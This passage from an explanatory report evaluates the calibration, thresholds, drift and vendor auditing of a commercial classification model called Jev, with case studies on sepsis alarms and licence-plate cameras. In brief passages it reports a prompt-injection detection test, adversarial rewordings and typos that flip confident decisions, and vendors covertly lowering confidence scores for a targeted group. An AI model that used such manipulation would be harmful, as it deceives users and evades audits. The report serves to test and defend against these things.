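Deußer and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, ran the broadest of these tests in September 2026. They wrote one question template for each of 37 public datasets, tried each template on 20 examples and then made no further changes to it. The datasets included film reviews, bank customers' queries, exam questions and contract clauses. The main test used 346,009 requests, took five and a quarter hours and cost $9.15. They also gave the same questions to two open language models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, and read the probabilities of the answer tokens directly.

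Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 of the 37 datasets and higher than Gemma on all 37. Its probabilities for Choice questions were well calibrated overall, with an ECE of 0.028 across 279,925 answers, but three large datasets supplied 63% of those answers. When each of the 22 Choice datasets counts equally, the average ECE is 0.061. The ECE was 0.03 or less on half of them and 0.279 on the worst, a set of short texts sorted by emotion. The labels in that set came from hashtags and are unreliable, so wrong labels may account for part of that error. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets, and its calibration was generally worst where its accuracy was lowest. A buyer with a difficult task will therefore probably see a higher ECE than 0.028.

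Jev's probabilities for yes-or-no questions were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. On eight datasets with one such question per request, its average probability of "yes" was 0.465, while "yes" was correct 51.8% of the time. When a request contained many questions about things that are mostly absent, such as 28 different emotions, the average was 0.209 and the true rate only 4.1%. These errors make the usual threshold of 0.5 risky. Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 116 messages, some of which contained hidden instructions meant to hijack a language model. Jev ranked the attacks above the harmless messages very reliably (AUROC 0.982), but at a threshold of 0.5 it caught only half of them. It raised no false alarms, so a lower threshold would have worked better, but a buyer would need labelled messages to find it.

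Jev's confidence was useful for deciding which answers to accept:

| Task | Accuracy on all answers | Accuracy on the most confident half |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting bank customers' queries into 77 types | 79.7% | 96.3% |
| Identifying topics in 205 languages | 81.5% | 98.2% |
| Judging whether one text follows from another | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| Identifying emotions | 58.5% | 73.3% |

Based on this evidence, a company could reasonably automate half of the bank queries. But on the emotion task, more than a quarter of the answers were wrong even in the most confident half.

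Jev's probabilities are less clearly better than those of Qwen, an ordinary language model. The half of Qwen's answers with the highest confidence was 94.5% accurate on the bank queries and 88.0% accurate on the third task, close to Jev's results. Averaged over the 33 datasets with a Choice or yes-or-no question, Jev had an ECE of 0.074 and Qwen had 0.075. When all Choice answers were pooled, Qwen's ECE was 0.063, worse than Jev's, mainly because of the large multilingual datasets. Jev's advantages over Qwen are that it is more accurate on most tasks and doesn't require running a large model.

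One dataset also tested Jev on unfamiliar inputs. It had 150 types of request and an extra option for out-of-scope requests. Jev chose that option for 77.6% of the out-of-scope requests, and 94.1% of its out-of-scope choices were correct. But about 18% of all requests were out of scope, far more than most buyers would see. If the share were 1% and Jev behaved the same way, only about 42% of its out-of-scope choices would be correct.

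A model tested on public data may have seen that data in training. On MMLU, a well-known set of exam questions, Jev was right on 94.3% of the questions from calculation-heavy subjects and 91.3% of the others. This is surprising, because TypeSafe lists arithmetic as one of Jev's weaknesses, and both open models did worse on the calculation-heavy subjects. Deußer and colleagues think exposure during training is the most plausible explanation, but they can't confirm it without the training data. If they are right, Jev's accuracy on these questions would overstate its accuracy on new ones.

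### Jev and Laya on the same questions

Brom compared Jev in October 2026 with the open model Laya. Both models answered the same 2,000 questions in Portuguese and the same 2,000 in English. Each question gave a short request of the kind people make to a voice assistant and five possible intents. Brom used half of the questions to fit temperatures and choose thresholds, and got these results on the other half:

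| | Accuracy | ECE as returned | ECE after temperature scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 94.7% | 0.020 | not applied | 0.905 |
| Jev, English | 96.2% | 0.019 | not applied | 0.894 |
| Multilingual Laya, Portuguese | 73.1% | 0.110 | 0.045 | 0.825 |
| Multilingual Laya, fine-tuned, Portuguese | 97.3% | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.928 |

An ECE of about 0.02 is good on a sample of this size, and an AUROC of about 0.90 means Jev's scores ranked its answers well. Answers with a probability of at least 0.97 were very reliable, with 6 errors among 819 in Portuguese and 5 among 862 in English.

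Without extra training, Laya was much worse than Jev. After fine-tuning on 11,274 labelled Portuguese requests, which took less than two minutes on one graphics processor, it did better than Jev on every measure in the table. But it had also learned how common each intent was. When Brom sent the fine-tuned model an empty message with the same five options, it chose the right intent 42% of the time, up from 18% before fine-tuning. An insurer's fine-tuned model could have the same advantage, and lose it if the mix of claims changed.

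The task was also fairly easy, because Brom had drawn the four wrong options at random. When the wrong options came, where possible, from the same subject area as the right one, Jev's accuracy fell by about four percentage points in each language. An insurer's teams may also be hard to tell apart, so a test should use the insurer's real list of teams.

### Is a probability of 1.00 always right?

In Portuguese, Jev gave a probability of 1.00 to 728 of the 1,000 answers in Brom's reporting half, and 724 of those were right (99.45%, with a 95% interval from 98.60% to 99.85%). In English, 776 of the 780 answers given a probability of 1.00 were right. TypeSafe's statement about a probability of 1.0 is therefore false if taken literally.

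However, Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so 1.00 can stand for anything from 0.995 upwards. If the unrounded values were all 0.995, a calibrated model would average 3.6 errors among the 728 Portuguese answers and 3.9 among the 780 English ones, so four errors would be normal. If the unrounded values averaged 0.999, four or more errors would occur in fewer than 1% of such samples, in either language. Only TypeSafe can see the unrounded values, so outsiders can't properly test its most precise claim.

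Rounding also limits what a buyer can do with the scores. Nearly three quarters of the Portuguese answers tie at 1.00, and no threshold can separate them. Suppose the insurer wanted to promise 99% accuracy and found 4 errors among 728 answers at 1.00. If the true accuracy were exactly 99%, it would see 4 or fewer errors about 15% of the time. That is too often for Learn then Test to certify the threshold, and the insurer has no stricter one to try. Rounding is also why Brom didn't apply temperature scaling to Jev.

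Low probabilities have a similar problem. Tang and Zheng's *Typed Decision Models* cites a study that used Jev to extract facts from police reports of road crashes. None of Jev's 2.4 million answers had a probability below 0.01. For something that happens in one crash in 1,000, a probability of 0.01 is ten times too high. Jev's probabilities implied an average rate of 4.8%, against 2.7% in a sample of human judgments.

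### How often did a threshold keep its promise?

Brom then tested accuracy promises by simulation. The basic version treated the 2,000 labelled questions as all the traffic a buyer might receive. Brom drew a random sample of 1,000, used it to choose a threshold, and checked that threshold's accuracy on the full 2,000. Brom repeated this thousands of times to measure how often each method of choosing a threshold missed the target, and counted a promise as broken if the miss rate was clearly above 5%.

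Choosing the lowest threshold that reached the target in the sample failed to meet the guarantee in 147 of 190 such evaluations, which covered several versions of Laya and several datasets. Learn then Test, which requires a statistical margin, met the guarantee in all 190.

| | Evaluations | Kept with measured accuracy | Kept with Learn then Test | Accepted per 1,000, measured accuracy | Accepted per 1,000, Learn then Test |
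|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 18 | 5 | 18 | 659 | 478 |
| Laya as released | 82 | 5 | 82 | 277 | 89 |
| Laya, fine-tuned | 90 | 32 | 90 | 737 | 652 |

Most of this evidence concerns Laya, but Jev shows the same pattern. On average, Jev's thresholds missed the target in 29% of draws when Brom chose them by measured accuracy and in 1.2% with Learn then Test. However, a method can avoid missing the target by accepting nothing. On one dataset of political claims, no threshold was good enough, and Learn then Test never missed the target because it sent every claim to a person.

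The number of answers lost to the guarantee depends mostly on the target. At a 95% target in Portuguese, Learn then Test accepted 974 of every 1,000 Jev answers, 19 fewer than the simpler method. At a 99% target, it accepted 338, compared with 848 for the simpler method. The fine-tuned Laya had higher accuracy and probabilities stored to five decimals, and Learn then Test accepted 851 of its answers at the 99% target.

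These simulations check a threshold on the same collection of questions that supplied the sample. Brom therefore repeated six cases with about 3,000 new questions in each language, taken from unused parts of the same dataset. In four cases the results held up, and Learn then Test missed the target in at most 3.8% of draws. In the other two it broke the promise. Both involved Laya:

- The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 96.5% on the new questions, and thresholds chosen for a 99% promise missed it in 30% of draws.
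- An English version of Laya was about as accurate as before, but its confidence ranked the new questions differently. It missed a 95% promise in 6.1% of draws, just over the limit.

The first failure is more worrying. Brom suspects that the original test questions included near-copies of questions used for fine-tuning, which would have made the model look better than it was. An insurer could make the same mistake by fine-tuning on some letters about a storm and testing on others with nearly the same wording. Learn then Test assumes that the test sample resembles later inputs, so its mathematics was not at fault.

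### The same question, asked differently

The findings are less favourable on whether the probabilities depend on the claim, as a buyer would expect, rather than on how the question is worded.

Each option in a Choice can have a name and a description. In an experiment that Tang and Zheng review, Sun and colleagues swapped the names "yes" and "no" but left the descriptions in place, so "yes" now labeled the description of a negative answer. A model that followed the descriptions would have done equally well either way. Jev's AUROC for the task fell from 0.815 to 0.581, not far above chance. An insurer could cause a milder version of this problem by keeping the queue name "motor" after the team has taken over bicycles and boats. In another of the reviewed papers, asking for a grade through a Score question instead of a Choice changed accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points.

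Extra text in the input can change Jev's decision even when it doesn't affect the right answer. In another of the papers, a neutral addition changed only 2.2% of the decisions that Jev had got right. When the experimenter searched for additions that would mislead the model, 61.4% of those decisions changed, and in nearly three quarters of the changed decisions Jev gave the wrong option a probability of at least 0.7. Most customers don't write claims this way, but anyone who gains from a particular decision and can try many wordings might find one that gets past the threshold.

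The evidence on option order is more reassuring, though thin. Deußer and colleagues checked for memorised answer positions by moving every answer to a different letter in the 2,207 calculation-heavy MMLU questions, and Jev's accuracy stayed at 94.3%. The result doesn't show whether individual probabilities changed, and Jev may have seen these questions in training.

*TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), which Brom cites, found Jev sensitive to wording and consistently underconfident on synthetic data labelled according to written policies. When one kind of mistake mattered more than the other, acting on Jev's probabilities could be worse than simply taking its top answer. The underconfidence contrasts with Jev's overconfidence on most of the public datasets, possibly because labels produced by a fixed rule contain fewer mistakes than labels from people or hashtags. Because the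 direction of the error varies, a buyer can't correct Jev's probabilities by always raising or always lowering them a little.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

If there is a 70% chance that a claim belongs in the household category, there must be a 30% chance that it doesn't. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, checked whether Jev's answers obey rules like this. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which was right. For each label, they asked Jev whether it was the right one, whether it was not, and whether the right one was among the other two. They also asked a Choice question with all three labels.

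The probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Across 480 pairs, Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average, and 19% were off by more than 0.1. In 32 pairs, both probabilities were on the same side of 0.5, so software with a threshold there would have accepted or rejected both a statement and its negation. Jev's answers vary slightly when someone repeats a request, but that explains only about a fifth of the average discrepancy. The contradictions were mostly in cases where Jev was unsure, which are the cases a threshold is meant to handle.

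Exactly one of the three statements about each item is true, so the three separate yes-or-no probabilities should also add up to 1. Jev's added up to 1.14 on average, which shows a calibration error without any need for labels. Its average probability was 0.380 instead of one third, so it overstated "yes" by about 0.047.

Qwen was less consistent. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to a value that was off from 1 by 0.293 on average when Li and colleagues used token probabilities, and by 0.122 when they asked for percentages. TypeSafe also tells developers that answers to separate questions may be inconsistent, so Jev's contradictions break no promise, but they do affect how a buyer should test it. Jev's probability for a label differed by 0.09 on average between the yes-or-no and Choice versions of a question. A claim given 0.88 in one version could easily get 0.79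 in the other, which is below a threshold of 0.85. Testing a threshold on Choice questions therefore doesn't show the insurer whether it works for yes-or-no questions about the same claims.

### How careful were the outside evaluators?

Independent tests are only as good as their methods, and many of the first ones were hurried. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers on typed decision models posted between 19 and 24 September, the first within four days of Jev's release. They drew up a checklist of 14 items and counted how many of the 27 papers that evaluated a model met each item they could score. Some items applied to only part of the group:

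| Check | Papers that did it |
|---|---|
| Gave intervals or significance tests for the main results | 15 of 27 |
| Measured calibration, if they used the probabilities or called them calibrated | 13 of 17 |
| Looked at individual decisions across repeated, reordered or reworded requests | 17 of 26 |
| Compared with the label probabilities of an ordinary language model | 5 of 26 |
| Tested whether option names affected the answers | 1 of 27 |
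| Set thresholds without using the test data | 7 of 7, with 3 unclear |

Four papers relied on Jev's probabilities, or described them as calibrated, without measuring their calibration. Only one tested option names, and its result was among the worst in the literature. At least seven papers changed their design, measures or thresholds after seeing results. Several also reported that Jev matched a stronger model on tests so easy that nearly every model got full marks, such as 63 out of 63.

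Comparing the product with an ordinary language model shows what the product adds. Researchers who made this comparison, mostly with open models of the same type as Jev, found no clear gain in accuracy from the typed design. This is consistent with the similar average ECEs of Jev and Qwen.

The review is limited to nine days of work on essentially one version of Jev. It relied partly on language models to extract the data, although a second pass rechecked the figures. It also predates the three larger audits described above. Those audits are more careful in several ways, with confidence intervals and comparisons on identical questions, but none repeated the option-name test on Jev.

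### What could an ordinary buyer repeat?

The requests themselves cost almost nothing. Deußer and colleagues spent $9.40 on Jev for their whole study, including pilots and extra tests, and Li and colleagues spent less than 8 cents. Brom's questions cost 1.6 cents per 1,000. An insurer with longer claims would pay more, since the price depends on length, but still very little. With 500 claims and four teams, it could run these checks:

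| Check | Labels needed | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ECE, AUROC and a threshold | 500 | 500 |
| Share of answers at 1.00 that are right | The same 500 | None extra |
| Same request repeated | None | 500 |
| Teams listed in a different order | None | 500 |
| Team names replaced with neutral codes | None | 500 |
| "Is this a household claim?" and "Is this not a household claim?", for every team | None | 4,000 |

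At 2,000 tokens per request, all 6,000 requests would cost about 50 cents. The last four checks can show that Jev is inconsistent, but passing them doesn't show that it is right. For comparison, when Brom sent questions to Jev three times, the chosen option stayed the same for 99.3% of them, but only about 95% of the probabilities stayed within 0.01.

Labelling is the main expense. If reading a claim costs €8, as in the earlier example, 500 labels cost €4,000, or €8,000 with two readers per claim. The researchers avoided this cost by using public datasets that already had labels. If an insurer used a larger language model to label the claims instead, it could miss the most dangerous errors. In a study of grading that Tang and Zheng cite, other language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on its most confident mistakes. TypeSafe's comparison with two leading models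 has the same weakness.

A buyer doesn't have to write all the software, because Deußer and colleagues published their test program and every raw response, and Brom published a tool that checks accuracy promises. Repeating the comparison with Qwen is harder because it took 17.4 hours on a type of graphics processor that few insurers own. A buyer also can't recover the decimals that Jev rounds away or find out which public datasets it was trained on. Not knowing the datasets matters less if the buyer tests Jev on unpublished claims from the buyer's own files.

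## Does a passed test still hold when the inputs or the model change?

Learn then Test certifies a threshold only for later inputs that resemble the test sample, and a buyer's inputs rarely stay the same for long. They change when customers start writing from their phones or the insurer opens a branch abroad, and the model itself changes when the vendor releases a new version. Brom measured how much change a certified threshold could withstand. For Jev, set up in English, the limit was a loss of about one percentage point of accuracy.

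### A threshold set in English

Brom's questions come from a collection of the same requests in 52 locales (languages or regional varieties such as European Portuguese). Brom used English requests to choose a threshold for a 95% promise, applied it unchanged in the 51 other locales, and repeated this with 2,000 random samples. The promise held in eight locales. In each of the other 43, the threshold missed the target in at least 31% of the repeats, and in some it missed in every repeat. The promise held in no more locales with Learn then Test than with a threshold chosen by measured accuracy.

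With the English threshold, Jev accepted more than 99% of the English answers, and 96.2% of the accepted ones were right. The promise can absorb only the difference between that figure and the target:

$$\text{margin}=P(\text{right}\mid C\ge t)-\text{target}$$

Here the margin is 1.2 points, or 12 errors per 1,000 accepted answers, because 962 are right and the promise requires 950. Jev's accuracy in the other locales was 0.3 to 9.4 points lower than in English, with the largest losses in Javanese, Swahili, Khmer and Welsh. The promise held in every locale where the loss was at most 1.1 points and failed in the rest.

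A buyer can get a larger margin by using a stricter threshold. In the insurer's earlier table, a threshold of 0.90 accepts half of the claims at a measured accuracy of 96.8%, which leaves a margin of 1.8 points. A threshold of 0.98 leaves 3.5 points but accepts only a fifth of the claims. The insurer would have to choose the stricter threshold itself, because Learn then Test selects the loosest one that passes.

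Jev's probabilities stayed well calibrated in every locale, with an ECE between 0.009 and 0.030, but the promise still broke. This can happen when the mix of scores above the threshold changes. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model accepts every answer that scores above 0.50. In English, 95% of its accepted answers score 0.98 and 5% score 0.60, so about 96% are right. In Khmer, 80% score 0.98 and 20% score 0.60, so only about 90% are right.

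In principle, a buyer could detect that change without any labels from the average score of the accepted answers. But an ECE of 0.03 allows that average to be wrong by up to three percentage points, which makes the check too imprecise for a margin this small.

Choosing a new threshold for each language helps, but not everywhere. When Brom tried this with Laya fine-tuned in Portuguese, thresholds chosen with Learn then Test met the target in 20 of the 51 locales, compared with nine for thresholds chosen by measured accuracy. Each result comes from a single set of 1,000 test questions, so the counts are rough.

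### Ordinary typing errors

Brom also left the language alone and made the requests messier. The mixed version had typing errors in 10% of the words, some swapped words, and no capitals, punctuation or accents. Brom set the thresholds on clean text, using a rule with a statistical margin similar to Learn then Test:

| | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, messy | 95% promise missed, clean | 95% promise missed, messy |
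|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Jev, English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned Laya, Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned Laya, English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |

Fine-tuned Laya started with a larger margin than Jev but lost more accuracy. Jev fell below its promised accuracy more often in English than in Portuguese, even though it is more accurate in English. This is probably because its English accuracy was already above 95%, so the threshold flagged almost nothing. In Portuguese the threshold flagged some doubtful answers, which were probably among the first that typing errors made wrong.

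A badly placed typo can change a model's answer even when its confidence score is high. For each of 200 Portuguese requests, Brom searched for the single typo that most reduced fine-tuned Laya's confidence in its answer. These typos changed the answer on 27.5% of the requests. Across all the answers changed by this kind of search, the median probability before the typo was 0.9999. In one English example, changing "open temperature" to "open temprature" switched the model's answer from a weather request to playing music. Brom didn't run this search on Jev.

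Training on noisy text recovered about half of the loss in Portuguese without detectably worsening results on clean text. A buyer who can't retrain the model can still keep the test sample as noisy as the real claims. If someone at the insurer tidies the claims before labelling them, the resulting threshold is valid for tidy claims but may not be for the originals.

### Other subjects and other mixtures

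Jev's calibration held up across languages but not across tasks. Its ECE was 0.020 on the Portuguese requests, 0.076 on news headlines, 0.087 on a set of real and fake news, 0.162 on political claims and 0.171 on financial tweets. Its most confident answers about political claims had an average confidence of 0.82 but an accuracy of only 0.60. A low ECE that the vendor or another customer measured on a different task is therefore weak evidence that the model is well calibrated on the insurer's claims.

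Fine-tuning on the buyer's own task can hide a different weakness. On the news set, fine-tuned Laya told real from fake 98% of the time, compared with 72% for Jev. When Brom removed the punctuation, fine-tuned Laya's accuracy fell by 34 percentage points. The fake items contained more exclamation marks and quotation marks, and the model had learned to rely on them. Test items from the same source had the same punctuation pattern, so an ordinary test could not have exposed the problem. Similarly, an insurer that trains on letters from one office could get a model that relies on that office's template.

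Sometimes only the proportions of each kind of input change, as in the earlier example of typed and handwritten claims. If the insurer has measured the accuracy of accepted outputs for each kind of claim, it can calculate in advance whether a different mix would break the promise.

Iqbal and colleagues isolated this kind of change by resampling five public datasets. Across 2,000 simulated mixtures, Jev's calibration error and the extra errors at its threshold grew on average by at most one percentage point more than those of a classifier fine-tuned for each task. Jev therefore doesn't seem unusually fragile in this respect, although one point is nearly all of the margin it had in English.

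### What a 5% audit can catch

A buyer that can't predict how the inputs will change has to monitor the results. Brom simulated this with Laya, on streams of 9,000 requests that changed between the 3,000th and the 5,000th request. In one set of streams, requests from five new subject areas began arriving. In another, two pairs of intents swapped labels, as if two of the insurer's teams had exchanged duties. A third set switched from Portuguese to English, which did not reduce the model's accuracy.

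Labels came from people handling every flagged request and checking a random 5% of the accepted ones. Only the random checks gave evidence about accepted outputs, and a window of 500 requests supplied at most about 25 of them. One window can't distinguish a system that is right 97% of the time from one that is right 92% of the time. With 25 labels, the first will show two or more errors in 17% of windows, and the second will average two errors per window.

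An automatic scheme that retrained only when it was 99% sure of a broken promise therefore reacted very late. Its first retraining typically came 1,924 requests after the new subjects appeared, and 2,792 requests after the labels swapped. Other schemes acted on a fixed schedule. The table gives the share of windows after the change in which fewer than 95% of accepted outputs were right:

| | New subject areas | Swapped labels |
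|---|---|---|
| No response | 94% | 96% |
| Retrain every 3,000 requests | 83% | 62% |
| Reset the threshold in every window | 37% | 21% |

Resetting the threshold with Learn then Test worked best of the nine schemes in the main experiment, because it could respond by flagging more requests. To do this, it needed people to label 302 of every 1,000 requests in the streams with new subjects and 572 in those with swapped labels, compared with 110 and 133 for the cautious retraining scheme.

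It still left more than a third of the windows below target in the first case. The threshold for each window comes from labels on earlier windows, and just after a change most of those labels describe the old situation. In a follow-up, Brom tracked accuracy separately for each range of confidence and discounted old labels faster. This reduced the share of windows below target to 26% with new subjects, at a higher total cost. With swapped labels, 22% remained below target.

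Resetting worked much better when the problem was familiar. In streams where typing errors came and went in a regular cycle, fewer than 1% of windows fell below the target. Brom thinks a person has to decide what to do about the model after a lasting drop of the size in the table. For example, an insurer might send all claims of the affected kind to clerks until it has enough new labels for a new test.

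### A sepsis alarm at another hospital

Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC here is the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*).

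At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%. Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, so about seven alerts in eight were false. The model also missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis. Some of the gap between the two AUROCs is probably because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, but a hospital that relied on Epic's figure would still have been misled.

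Test results also depend on when the predictions are made. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, retested Epic's sepsis model at Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. On predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the model did about as well as chance. Much of its apparent accuracy came from data about the doctors' own actions. Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to fit it to their own patients before using it. Results for the first version don't carry over to the new one, so each hospital has to test again.

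### Licence plates in Roseville

Flock Safety sells cameras that read licence plates and alert the police when a plate matches a "hotlist" of wanted vehicles. Police in Roseville, California, examined the 1,427 alerts they received in 2023 and 2024 and found that the cameras had misread the plate in 71% of them, according to Davis Vanguard's *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts* (2026), which draws on an investigation by Business Insider. Flock says that its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly in optimal conditions. News reports often set the two figures against each other, but they are shares of different things:

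| Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|
| Over 96% right | Characters, in optimal conditions |
| 93% right | Plates that pass a camera |
| 71% misread | Alerts sent to Roseville police |
| 9 in a million inaccurate | Alerts that somebody flagged as wrong |

The 96% figure is the share of characters read correctly, though it is often taken for the share of plates. *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, a post by the public relations firm Red Banyan, points out that if errors were independent, a camera that read 96% of characters correctly would read a whole seven-character plate correctly only 75% of the time (0.96⁷). The 93% figure for whole plates is a separate claim by Flock, cited by the Institute for Justice (2026), an American law firm that campaigns on civil liberties. Both figures could be right if errors cluster, as they would when one blurred photograph spoils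 several characters.

Neither figure measures the accuracy of alerts. Correctly reading an ordinary car's plate triggers no alert, so nearly all the correct readings are left out when alerts are counted. Suppose the cameras photograph a million plates, 100 of them on wanted cars, and read 93% correctly. That gives 93 true alerts. The cameras also misread about 70,000 ordinary plates, and if one misreading in 300 matches the hotlist, they send 233 false alerts. Then 71% of the alerts are misreadings, although 93% of the plates were read correctly. The 100 and the 300 are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to flags on rare unfamiliar claims.

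The error rate in the last row of the table comes from Security Management, a trade magazine that could not verify it, and includes only errors that somebody flagged. Roseville alone had about 1,000 misread alerts in two years. At nine errors per million alerts, it would take more than 110 million alerts to produce that many. A buyer should treat a rate of reported errors as a lower limit.

Conditions in Roseville also differed from those behind Flock's figure. Roseville photographed cars only from behind to avoid recording drivers' faces. Flock says the town also used older cameras, mounted higher and farther from the road than the company recommends. These differences may well explain much of the error rate, so other towns can't predict their own results from Roseville's. For the same reason, a figure for optimal conditions was of little use to Roseville. Red Banyan recounts that 16 of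 17 alerts were wrong in one week in 2025.

None of the false alerts led to a traffic stop. Sims notes in *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* that Roseville officers must verify every alert, which California does not require. An audit in Los Angeles found that 161 of 498 alerts were false. A test of the cameras would not have detected this problem, because the cameras had read the plates correctly but the hotlists still included stolen cars that the police had recovered.

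### Is it still the same model?

The model can also change while the buyer's inputs stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes how providers usually offer an endpoint (the address that receives a buyer's requests) pinned to a particular model version. Providers may still change the software or hardware behind a pinned endpoint, even though pinning implies that the model will stay the same. They may also modify the model itself, for example to block a new way around its safeguards.

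Brom queried two versions of Jev, 1.13 and 1.14, in the same study. They chose the same option for 98.6% of the Portuguese requests and 99.1% of the English ones. The insurer can make a similar comparison without labels by running both versions on the same claims and measuring the share of answers that differ. Accuracy on those claims can't have fallen by more than that share. For Jev in English, even if every changed answer had gone from right to wrong, the loss would have been 0.9 points, less than the margin of 1.2. The scores can also change, so the insurer should compare which claims each version accepts.

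That check requires access to both versions. If the provider replaces a model without notice, the buyer has only the new responses and whatever it saved earlier. If an endpoint returns token probabilities, small changes to the model are fairly easy to detect. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* compares those probabilities over time, using a statistical test that allows for their normal variation. This method detected changes more accurately than methods that use only the returned text, and it cost far less. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects buyers to many providers, returned token probabilities.

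Other tests use only the text a model returns. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites one that uses eight specially written questions to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy. This can catch a provider that swaps in a quite different model, but the same paper cites researchers who concluded that software tests don't reliably detect subtle substitutions.

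Honest providers can serve the same model in different ways, so *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether an endpoint's responses fall outside the range of legitimate variation, not whether they match a reference exactly. The test stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 honest endpoints and detected a 10% rate of substitution with a few hundred requests, which cost a few cents. It also needs a few minutes of scoring on the auditor's own graphics processor, so it suits models whose weights are public. An insurer that uses Jev has no copy to compare. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026) offers another low-cost test, for relays that pass requests on to other companies' models.

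These tests look for a swapped model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* points out that an endpoint's behaviour can also change when the provider has swapped nothing and believes it is still serving the same model. That case matters just as much to the insurer, because its threshold can fail whatever the cause.

### A fixed set of probes

Brom recommends rerunning a fixed set of questions on a schedule and comparing accuracy and ECE each time. The insurer could set aside 500 labelled claims for this. It would pay for the labels once, and each run would cost about four cents at Jev's price.

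Because the claims are the same every time, the insurer can compare the results claim by claim using McNemar's test. Suppose 12 answers have gone from right to wrong since last month and 3 from wrong to right. If nothing had changed, each of the 15 would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 3.5% of the time. If instead 10 had gone from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, accuracy on the probes would have fallen by one percentage point, but a split at least that uneven would occur 30% of the time by chance. With 500 probes, the insurer can therefore miss a loss nearly as large as Jev's margin in English.

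The insurer can make the check more sensitive by also tracking how many answers and scores have changed at all. It should run the set several times on the first day to measure the normal variation, which for Jev would be three or four changed answers in 500. Weekly runs need a stricter significance level than 5%, or the insurer could expect two or three false alarms a year even if the model never changed.

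The probes can't detect new kinds of claim, because the set stays fixed while the customers change. The random checks of accepted claims can detect a drop in accuracy caused by a change in either the model or the customers, but they can't identify which. If accuracy falls in the random checks but the model answers the probes as before, the claims have probably changed, and the insurer should label a new sample and reset its threshold. If the model's answers to the probes have changed too, the insurer should ask the vendor what changed before spending money on labels.

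## What can a buyer require of a vendor, by proof, contract or law?

If the insurer's probes show that the model has changed, the insurer can ask the vendor what happened, but the vendor doesn't have to answer unless a contract or law requires it to. The same is true of most things a buyer would like to know. The vendor chooses the test data, the measure and which results to publish, and it earns more when those results look good. It can mislead buyers without lying, for example by testing the model on ten datasets and publishing only the best three results, or by quoting its ECE when its AUROC is poor.

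The vendor also controls the confidence scores. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a vendor can lower them for a chosen group of people without making the model less accurate, so a test of accuracy alone would not detect the change. A lender could use this to push those applicants into slow reviews instead of openly refusing them, and the reviews would look like ordinary caution.

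### A proof of calibration that keeps the model secret

Rabanser and colleagues propose to catch this with a zero-knowledge proof. This is a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement about hidden data is true, without revealing anything else about the data. Here the hidden data is the model, and the statement is that its scores are calibrated to within a set tolerance. The procedure has five steps:

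1. The auditor supplies reference inputs with their right answers. It also fixes the number of bins and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy that it will tolerate in any bin.
2. The vendor commits to its model. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because nobody can read the weights from it and the vendor can't change them afterwards.
3. For each reference input, the vendor proves that the committed model produces a certain set of probabilities, which stay hidden.
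4. The vendor sorts the inputs into bins by their top probability. For each bin it keeps hidden totals of the inputs, their confidence and the right answers, and it proves that every addition is correct.
5. The vendor proves whether the gap in every bin is within the tolerance. The auditor learns only "pass" or "fail".

Suppose one bin holds 50 loan applicants with an average confidence of 0.60, and the model is right about 46 of them. The gap between its accuracy (0.92) and its confidence is 0.32, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.05, so the model fails. The auditor doesn't learn the size of the gap or which bin caused the failure.

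A buyer who has the scores can calculate the ECE without the proof. The proof protects against a vendor that recognises the test inputs and returns better scores for them, because invented scores would fail at step 3. It also lets an outside auditor check a model when the vendor won't reveal the model's scores.

Rabanser and colleagues tested the method by tampering with models for several tasks and measuring calibration before and after. The tampering never changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

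| What the model predicts | Share of cases targeted | ECE before | ECE after | Gap in the targeted bin | Proof time per reference item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | 2.2% | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.114 | 0.42 s |
| High or low income | 8.4% | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.092 | 0.73 s |
| Age, from a photograph | 22.9% | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.329 | 333 s |
| Category of a small image | 1.0% | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.585 | under 333 s |

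An auditor needs to check each bin separately. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an overall ECE of 0.01 to 0.03, since no model is perfectly calibrated. At a tolerance of 0.03, the tampered loan and income models would both pass on overall ECE, but their targeted bins have conspicuous gaps of about 0.1.

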